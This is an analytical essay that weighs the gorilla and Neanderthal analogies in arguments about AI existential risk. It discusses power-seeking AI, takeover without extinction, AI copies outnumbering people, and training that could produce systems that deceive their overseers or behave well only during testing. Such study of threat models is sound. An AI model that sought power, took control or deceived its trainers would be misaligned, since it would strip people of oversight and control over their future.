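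The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He used it as background to a separate argument, in which AI systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal. His estimate of the chance that this leads to catastrophe by 2070, initially about 5 per cent and later more than 10, rests on that argument, not on the comparison with apes. In a 2024 essay, he reduced the species argument to the premise that AGI would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He still thought the logic weak, and regretted that the argument presents a meeting between species only as a conflict.

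The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the argument with extinct hominins instead of gorillas in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023), an essay about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Nine human species lived 300,000 years ago, he wrote, and only ours is left. He thought "we almost certainly killed them", but allowed that modern humans might simply have been better hunters. He compared companies that build AI to Neanderthals who invite modern humans into their camp, hoping to learn better ways to hunt. Richard Coyne, who summarised the essay on his blog, called this an old scenario, familiar from alien-invasion films and the history of colonialism. Its familiarity doesn't make the scenario false, but may make it seem better supported than it is.

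The argument has since become common in public debate. In June 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that anyone who wondered what life was like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Russell discussed the gorilla problem on the same podcast that December (*The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025). Two months later, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's warning that the race to build AI could risk human extinction.

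Hinton's example of chickens shows that a species can lose control without dying out. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there would be without people, yet they have no say in how they live or die.

### What has happened to the great apes

The comparison with gorillas is accurate in that humans hold power over them. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues (2018) combined surveys from western equatorial Africa and estimated that about 362,000 western lowland gorillas lived there in 2013 and that their number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, about 250,000 would remain in 2026, and the population would halve every 25 years, which is roughly one gorilla generation. The table gives recent estimates for several apes.

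| Ape | Estimated number | Date of estimate | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 316,000 | 2018 | Falling by 2.7% a year |
| Grauer's gorilla | 6,800 | 2021 | Falling |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | 2018 | Rising |
| Western chimpanzee | 53,000 | 2019 | Fell by 80% from 1990 to 2014 |
| Bornean orangutan | 70,000–100,000 | 2018 | Lost about 148,500 from 1999 to 2015 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | under 800 | 2017 | Falling |

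Great apes are declining mainly because of hunting, disease and the loss of forest. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) found that orangutan numbers on Borneo fell fastest where people cleared the forest for plantations. But most of the lost orangutans had lived in forest that was still standing, where the most likely cause was killing for food or to protect crops. Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues (2006) estimated that the Ebola virus killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003.

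Hardly anyone involved wanted the apes to die out. Logging companies wanted timber, hunters wanted meat to eat or sell, and farmers wanted land. The decline supports the claim that a more powerful species can do great harm without hostility, by pursuing other aims. Humans can also use their power to protect apes, as they have with mountain gorillas. The population in the Virunga mountains grew from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 by 2016, after governments and conservation groups had paid for guards, vets and the removal of snares. Human control is incomplete, however, since nobody chose the Ebola outbreaks or could stop them.

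It is less clear that cognitive ability explains this power. Modern humans have lived in Africa for about 300,000 years, but gorillas were still widespread when Western scientists first described them in 1847. Human brains have not improved since then, but the number of people has grown, and they have gained more access to guns, roads and distant markets. Orangutans are a partial exception, because they disappeared from mainland Asia and Java long before modern industry, and hunting may have contributed.

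Intelligence is still part of the explanation. Currie and Meneganzin test a factor by asking whether changing it would have changed the outcome, and animals with the minds of chimpanzees could not have invented guns or organised a timber trade. But greater intelligence alone is not enough. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Katja Grace (2022) makes the same point about elephants and gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Humans differ from chimpanzees in particular abilities, such as language and passing on complicated skills, so the premise should be about those abilities, not intelligence in general.

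### What the extinct hominins add

Brain size seems to explain the difference between humans and gorillas, whose brains are a little over a third the size of ours. In describing the gorilla problem, Campanella (2024) writes that "much bigger brains" led to human domination of the world. In a later essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel accuses people who dismiss AI risk of believing that humans are exempt from "cold iron laws about intelligence, brain size, and evolution".

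The hominins do not follow any such law. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and their brain anatomy suggests at most a slight difference in cognitive ability. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain about a third the size of ours, yet small hominins lived on Flores for roughly 650,000 years, about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Survival therefore did not require a large brain. But *Homo floresiensis* disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans reaching its cave, so small hominins may have lasted that long only because the island protected them from rivals.

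Neanderthals are the more important case because both sides of the AI debate can use them. Hoel thinks that "some small difference was enough" to decide the outcome. If that difference was cognitive, AI only slightly more capable than people could be dangerous. But the evidence also fits explanations in which the two populations were equally able and modern humans prevailed through greater numbers, steady migration or better-connected groups. In that case, a population can be replaced by a rival no more intelligent than itself, which is hardly reassuring but does not support the premise that humans prevailed because of their cognitive abilities. The Neanderthals' survival of earlier encounters with modern humans does not support that premise either.

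Modern humans did not control Neanderthals as people now control gorillas. Conservationists count gorillas and argue about how many to protect, but we have no evidence that anyone 42,000 years ago knew Neanderthals were dying out. Hoel dismisses doubts about whether modern humans killed them as "academic quibbling", although the evidence of killing is much weaker than he suggests. He is right that his argument does not require a massacre, but it does require modern humans to have caused the disappearance. They probably contributed to it, because in simulations Neanderthals seldom died out across Europe unless modern humans spread in large numbers.

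Some versions of the argument also blame humans for too many extinctions. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large animals died out soon after people reached each new continent. A reader added that humans had also eliminated every other large-brained, upright ape, and predicted that people would die out as *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* had. All three disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Our ancestors may have competed with some of them, but nobody has shown that this caused their extinction. *Homo erectus* on Java had probably also died out before modern humans arrived.

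The forum post also includes a more hopeful comparison. Africa lost few of its large animals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans and adapted to them. The writer hopes that people could adapt to AI in a similar way. But the animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, whereas AI systems have improved greatly within a few years. Evolution is far too slow to keep up, so people would have to adapt through laws and institutions.

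### Individual intelligence and shared knowledge

Grace's main objection is that humans did not become powerful through individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob can do this because of knowledge accumulated over many generations, and because money, trade and communications let strangers work together. Carlsmith similarly notes that one person without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

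Intelligence also seems to bring only modest power within a society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She concludes that an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would not match what a whole society can do. Building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of his time.

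This objection weakens any version of the argument that compares one machine with one person, but several writers had already allowed for shared knowledge. Bostrom's account relied on achievements that accumulated over generations, and Ngo's on coordination and technology. They could restate the first premise to say that humans control other species because humans can cooperate in large numbers and build on what others have learned. The argument would then depend on whether AI systems could do the same.

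AI systems may be better than humans at sharing knowledge and working together. Hoel points out that an escaped AI system could copy itself a million times, and Ngo expected copying and learning from one another to matter as AI systems moved beyond human level. Carlsmith adds that software is much easier to edit than a brain, and that information passes more easily between computers than between people. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at using humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them better placed than a comparison of intelligence alone suggests.

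A rough calculation shows how much the ability to copy AI systems could matter. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, it used 300,000 person-years of labour. A million copies of a system that worked as fast as a person would supply as much in less than four months. However, each running copy needs its own share of computing hardware, and most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which software can do only through machines or people.

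Grace's remaining doubts are about whether people will give AI systems the rights that a person's power depends on, such as the rights to own property, sign contracts, earn money and hold office. If owners keep what their systems earn, the systems may become more useful without gaining power. Neanderthals, by contrast, could not decide what rights modern humans had. This difference protects people only as long as they can enforce the limits on AI systems and choose to keep them.

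### Built by people, not produced by evolution

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. If chimpanzees had been able to choose which apes had offspring, and had known what to look for, they might have ended up with friendlier humans. In his 2024 essay, he makes the same objection to comparing advanced AI to an alien invasion, because "we get to build the aliens".

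He and Ngo reply that building a system does not guarantee control over its aims. Engineers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, rather than by writing goals directly into it, and different aims can produce the same score. For example, a system trained to give answers that people approve of might come to value honesty or might learn to say whatever pleases them. Ngo therefore describes the training measure as a tool that shapes a system's motives but does not specify them. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but many of those descendants now use contraception.

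*AGI safety from first principles* goes further in its conclusion, predicting that the goals will be wrong by default because human desires are complicated and the available tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. Grace is more optimistic, suggesting that AI systems might learn human values from examples as well as they learn faces from photographs. Someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out something essential, much as a child may draw a face without a nose, but systems trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

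Faces are an easier case, though, because anyone can see when a picture of one is missing a nose. We cannot inspect a goal in this way, and a system that behaved well only during testing would pass. Grace accepts that such a system could have almost any goal. Her argument is therefore reassuring only about systems that do not deceive their trainers, and the disagreement depends largely on how likely training is to produce systems that do.

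The builders must also want a system that people can control. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has argued that people should accept AI as their successor. Partly in response, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said he would like to outlaw attempts to build AI that could overpower people and has its "own self-interest by design", according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*.

Dogs are a closer precedent for deliberate design than gorillas or Neanderthals, because people shaped their temperament by choosing which ones to breed. Most dogs are friendly, and the forum post cites them as an example of a good relationship between species. But dogs never became better than their breeders at planning or deception, so breeders could usually see what they had produced and correct their mistakes.

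## How far the Neanderthal case carries over to AI

People can correct their mistakes with AI only if they notice them in time. In the competition models, Neanderthals declined too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice. AI could change the balance of power much faster, though probably not the size of the human population.

### Speed

A human population that grows by 0.5 per cent a year doubles in about 139 years and needs about 2,070 years to grow 30,000-fold. Engineers can copy software in minutes if they have the hardware to run it. A company running 30,000 copies of one AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, could add more as fast as it found computers for them. The 30,000 copies would not be equivalent to 30,000 workers, however.

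In the competition equations, faster growth shortens every stage in proportion. With a 35 per cent higher carrying capacity, modern humans needed about 6,200 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the combined population. If both populations could double every year, the same change would take about 45 years. But people reproduce slowly, and their numbers also fall slowly unless something kills them. If each generation were two thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 22 generations, or 600 years, to fall to one million. Marcus van der Erve (2025), in an essay for a survey about the future of AI, expected falling fertility to phase out *Homo sapiens* gradually. Extinction within decades would require mass deaths as well as fewer births.

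People could lose control much sooner, because losing control requires no change in population. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that if events move too fast for people to take a real part in choosing the future, the result will probably be bad by human standards. It also gives the counterarguments that AI may speed up the ways people take part in decisions, and that it may not bring very rapid change. Unlike Neanderthals, people keep records and would notice a fall in births within a few years, but a gradual loss of influence is harder to detect because nobody measures it.

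### Numbers and shared skills

Neanderthals were few before modern humans settled in Europe. Even the highest estimate of their population, 70,000, is less than a hundred-thousandth of today's human population. Inbreeding, trouble finding partners and bad luck with births could threaten humanity only after some other disaster had killed almost everyone.

The newcomers' advantage in numbers is easier to imagine in AI. Schoenemann and colleagues compared Neanderthal and modern human brains and thought that the evidence "strongly points to demography and genetic swamping", possibly because of cultural differences. *More Evidence Neanderthals Were Intellectually Advanced* (2026), an article on the advocacy site Science and Culture, quotes the passage. If they are right, AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous in large enough numbers.

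In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal asked for a realistic account of how AI could cause extinction, beyond the claim that it would be very clever. The discussion began with Barnett (2023), *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a post by Matthew Barnett, who writes about the risks of AI. In December 2023, another commenter, Nick K., suggested an AI system as persuasive as the most persuasive people, but able to hold a million times as many conversations. If a person can manage ten serious conversations a day, such a system could talk to everyone on Earth in about 800 days. It would still have to persuade people who had been warned about it and who could talk to one another.

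AI systems also have an advantage in keeping skills. In Henrich's model of cultural evolution, a group needs many learners because most fall short of the expert they copy. A program can be copied exactly, so the copying loss α is zero and the number of learners needed to keep a skill falls to e^(−0.577), or about 0.56, which means one copy is enough. A Neanderthal community could lose a difficult craft when its best maker died.

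The comparison is weaker on what limits growth. Food set the carrying capacity for modern humans, and Neanderthals could do little about it. Chips and electricity set the carrying capacity for AI systems, and for now people make the chips and run the power stations. People can therefore still choose how large the newcomers' carrying capacity (K_S in the competition equations) becomes, although rival companies and governments may not agree on a limit.

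### Land, energy and materials

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how AI could destroy people without being hostile to them. Builders who put up a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants". Similarly, modern humans who hunted a valley's deer before the Neanderthals got to them may not have been trying to kill the Neanderthals.

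However, the builders destroy only one heap, and ants remain abundant because skyscrapers cover little of the land ants need. In the competition equations, the residents die out if a × K_S is greater than K_N. Modern humans and Neanderthals ate much the same food, so a was probably high. AI systems do not eat, so their a would be low. Suppose a were 0.01, meaning that each AI system reduced the food available to people by 1 per cent as much as an extra person would. People would then die out only if there were more than 100 AI systems for every person the Earth could feed without them. With half that many AI systems, the Earth could feed half as many people.

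A rough calculation for land gives a similar answer. A solar farm averages about 10 watts per square metre over day and night. Covering a tenth of the world's cropland, about 1.5 million square kilometres, would yield roughly 15 terawatts, about four times the electricity the world now uses. AI would have to grow enormously before it crowded out food production. Competition would affect people earlier through prices, because most people buy their food and energy. If companies running AI could pay more for power and water than households could, some people would go short while the total supply was still ample.

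### Trading with a stronger neighbour

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024) argues that an AI system would try to take over the world only if it could make and follow plans, had goals that power would serve, and found takeover more attractive than the best peaceful alternative. Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024 that the peaceful alternative would often be better. An AI system could gain the right to own its labour, sell its services and grow rich legally. War would use up resources, and people could shut the system down if its attempt failed. He also doubted that AI systems would unite against people, and thought conflict between mixed groups of people and AI systems was more likely. If powerful agents with different values always had reason to overpower others, he argued, history would contain far more violent takeovers than it does.

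Erich Grunewald replied that all of this had also been true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Attacking Neanderthals was risky, they had every reason to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided the danger. No single person controlled modern humans, and they probably often fought each other. Neanderthals died out anyway, and he thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He added that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, outnumber them, and multiply faster. But he did not consider the comparison conclusive.

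Barnett then separated two claims. He accepted the first, that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He had meant to dispute the second, that the more intelligent population will drive out the other *by default* unless the two share values. One extinction does not establish this second claim. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak.

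Grunewald's reply is strongest on unity. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the Neanderthals disappear even though each band acts on its own, so modern humans did not need to unite against them. The reply is weaker on trade, because there is no evidence that the two populations traded regularly, and they had no courts, money or contracts. The Neanderthal case therefore does not test Barnett's expectation that AI systems will respect the law partly because it would protect their earnings.

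The case does show that avoiding war may not be enough. If modern humans killed few Neanderthals, what they stood to lose by fighting may have deterred them, much as Barnett expects, yet the Neanderthals still disappeared. Barnett was less worried about a peaceful takeover, in which AI systems lawfully acquire almost all the wealth. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who joined the discussion, imagined AI systems deciding after such a takeover that people used too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights by legitimate means and cull them, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve.

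Barnett answered with a thought experiment about robots that behave and feel exactly as people do. He saw no more reason to object to these robots growing rich lawfully than to a group of people doing so. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots should be free to do this, but thought the people who create AI systems have a responsibility for what those systems become.

### Takeover without extinction, and extinction without takeover

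In the 2023 discussion, Barnett imagined scientists reviving the Neanderthals, making them smarter and stronger than people, and integrating them into society. In his scenario, they could eventually defeat humanity if they all joined forces. He still doubted that they would exterminate people in the near or medium term, even if their values were quite different. He therefore thought it reasonable to ask for a specific account of how they would cause human extinction, and to ask for the same kind of account about AI.

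Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Nick K. had written about taking over the world, not about extinction. Greenblatt thought an AI takeover, meaning a coup outside the law, was reasonably likely, at perhaps 25 per cent, but that extinction was unlikely even if a takeover happened. Barnett replied that titotal's original question had been about extinction. Both descriptions were accurate, and the distinction matters because evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the other.

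Greenblatt and Barnett also disagreed less about how much would be lost than their argument suggested. Greenblatt guessed that a future under AI systems that had seized control would be 10 to 30 per cent as valuable as one under human control. Barnett estimated that a future with AI systems that do not share human aims, if they were built immediately, would be 15 per cent as valuable as one with systems that do. Both offered these figures as rough judgements.

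Neanderthals fit Greenblatt's distinction in an unexpected way, because they died out although, as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to control them, whereas gorillas lost control of their future without dying out. Carlsmith's conditions cover systems that choose a plan because it leads to takeover, and modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals without meeting any of them. A safety test only for AI systems plotting against people would therefore miss the kind of replacement found in several Neanderthal models.

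### What might take the place of interbreeding

Neanderthals left some DNA in living people, but people and AI systems cannot have children together, so writers who want a comparison propose other kinds of merging. The Nation (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "the merge has begun" and, in 2025, that it "happens slowly". *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* proposes brain implants that engineers upgrade in small steps, so that each person has time to adjust. Engineers with better implants would then design better ones, until the implants turned their owners into a form of AI. Barnett suggested that merging with AI might be humanity's best hope of long-term survival, "perhaps like the Neanderthals".

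The unsigned essay *You can always choose the buggy* (2026) suggests that people can merge with AI without implants. They begin by using an AI assistant at work, then rely on it to think through problems and remember things, and each choice seems reasonable. The essay compares this with Neanderthals becoming *Homo sapiens* over generations, with no single moment of change, which is one of the less likely explanations of their disappearance.

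The arithmetic of absorption can still describe growing reliance on AI. If people handed over 2 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI systems each year, they would make 36 per cent of their decisions themselves after 50 years and 13 per cent after 100. But people could take decisions back as long as they still knew how to make them, whereas a population cannot recover distinctive genes that have disappeared.

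Absorption may not count as survival. In The Boston Globe's *In 'The Naked Neanderthal'* (2024), the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak says that a few shared genes do not mean that Neanderthals live on, and calls them "totally extinct". Antena 3's *Ce s-a întâmplat cu neanderthalienii?*, summarising a New York Times article, makes the similar point that Neanderthals would probably not think of themselves as still here. Someone who wants people to survive as people should therefore find little comfort in a merger with AI that preserves only 2 per cent of them.

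Others hope that AI will be humanity's heir. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), the scientist James Lovelock expects machines that build themselves to take over understanding the cosmos, and tells readers not to be afraid. Barnett is hopeful because AI systems learn from human writing, so they should end up closer to human values than aliens would. Greenblatt doubts this, because companies also train their systems by rewarding results, which could select for systems that trick their overseers.

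Natural selection removed much of the Neanderthal DNA that modern humans inherited. What AI systems inherit from human writing likewise depends on what later training keeps. Engineers, unlike natural selection, choose what to reward, so they have some influence over the outcome, even if they cannot see all of its effects.

### Whether early failures are reassuring

Modern humans met Neanderthals several times before they replaced them. Neanderthals lived in the Grotte Mandrin shelter again after what may have been a modern human visit.

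To a Neanderthal, this history would have been weak evidence that modern humans were no threat. Past disappointments with AI, and the limited harm done by systems that misbehaved, are likewise weak evidence that AI is no threat. If we know nothing about the odds beforehand and have seen *n* failures and no successes, a standard formula puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2). That is one in six after four failures and one in 12 after ten.

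The formula assumes the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next. They probably changed for modern humans, whose source population may have grown, and they certainly change for AI. The people of Skhul and Qafzeh could not pass on what they had learned to those who left Africa 50,000 years later, but AI developers record failures and build the next system to do better, so an early failure can make a later success more likely.

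People can also learn from early failures, which Neanderthals could hardly do when encounters were tens of thousands of years apart. A harmful but contained incident could lead governments to tighten the rules, but only if people treat it as a warning and not as evidence that AI is safe.

### Reasoning from one unexplained case

The table compares the proposed causes with the situation people face now.

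| Proposed cause | What it required | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a small population | Few, scattered Neanderthals | No, while people number in the billions |
| Steady arrivals | A large population elsewhere that kept sending newcomers | Partly: owners can keep adding copies, but need hardware |
| Competition for resources | Similar needs in the same places | Only if AI uses land and energy on a vast scale |
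| Better minds | A difference that nobody has demonstrated | AI's lead could be much larger, but the Neanderthal case does not show what it would do |
| Better-connected groups | Neighbours who could share skills and refuge | Partly: copies share skills exactly, but people are well connected too |
| Climate | Cold that emptied land for others to settle | No close counterpart |
| Absorption | Children of mixed parentage | No, only looser kinds of merging |
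| Killing | Repeated attacks, for which there is little evidence | Possible, but the Neanderthal case tells us little about the risk |
| Disease | Infections new to the residents | No, AI systems carry no infections |

The uncertainty about why Neanderthals disappeared matters more for some claims about AI than for others. The argument that AI could replace humans needs only an established, capable population that disappeared after another arrived, and good reason to think that the arrival contributed. Most of the explanations in the table are compatible with that. Predicting how AI would replace humans requires knowing which causes mattered and showing that AI shares them. Suppose we gave five explanations equal weight and thought that two of them could apply to AI. There would then be a 40 per cent chance that AI could repeat what happened to the Neanderthals, leaving aside how likely it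 would be to do so. The true figure could be higher, because several causes probably acted together and AI might also harm people in ways that no hominin could.

Even the modest claim is open to doubt, because Neanderthals might have died out without modern humans arriving. The simulations suggest this is unlikely, though they rest on uncertain assumptions about Neanderthal birth rates and movement. The Altai Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* also disappeared, which makes coincidence harder to believe. But these cases are not independent tests of what happens when one intelligent population meets another, because the newcomers were modern humans each time.

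Some writers believe that the more intelligent population always wins. According to *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's*, Richards and colleagues dispute this, along with the claim that AI would defeat people in a contest for resources. The Neanderthal case cannot settle whether the more intelligent population always wins, because nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals.

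### Theories that mirror their time

Because the cause is unsettled, people can also choose the explanation that worries them most. The historian Peter Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, argues that theories of the Neanderthals' disappearance tend to follow the fears of their time, such as immigration, pandemics and climate change. The American Scholar's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Prehistory* reports a broader view from another historian, Stefanos Geroulanos, who thinks that claims about the deep past reveal more about the period in which people make them than about the past itself.

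Slimak criticizes this habit but also shares it. In La Tercera's *Ludovic Slimak, paleoantropólogo francés*, he complains that researchers look for a Neanderthal equivalent of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and calls Neanderthals an excuse for talking about ourselves. In El País' *Ludovic Slimak sobre los neandertales* (2026), he says there are no data on the moment of extinction, yet attributes the extinction to a collapse of the Neanderthals' values. He also told La Tercera that the main problem for young people today is the collapse of their values.

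A theory can reflect its time and still be true. People who had lived through a pandemic may have been readier to consider disease as an explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, but ancient DNA could still confirm or refute it. Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, notes that views of Neanderthals have followed cultural fashions but that hard science has also changed them. For instance, DNA ended the long dispute about whether Neanderthals were among our ancestors.

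Sahlins's point is more serious for arguments about AI. Someone who already fears a cleverer rival may prefer the theory that modern humans won through intelligence, and then cite the Neanderthals as evidence for that fear. Someone who hopes to merge with machines may likewise prefer the theory that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. In both cases the comparison adds no evidence beyond what archaeologists and geneticists have found for the theory itself.
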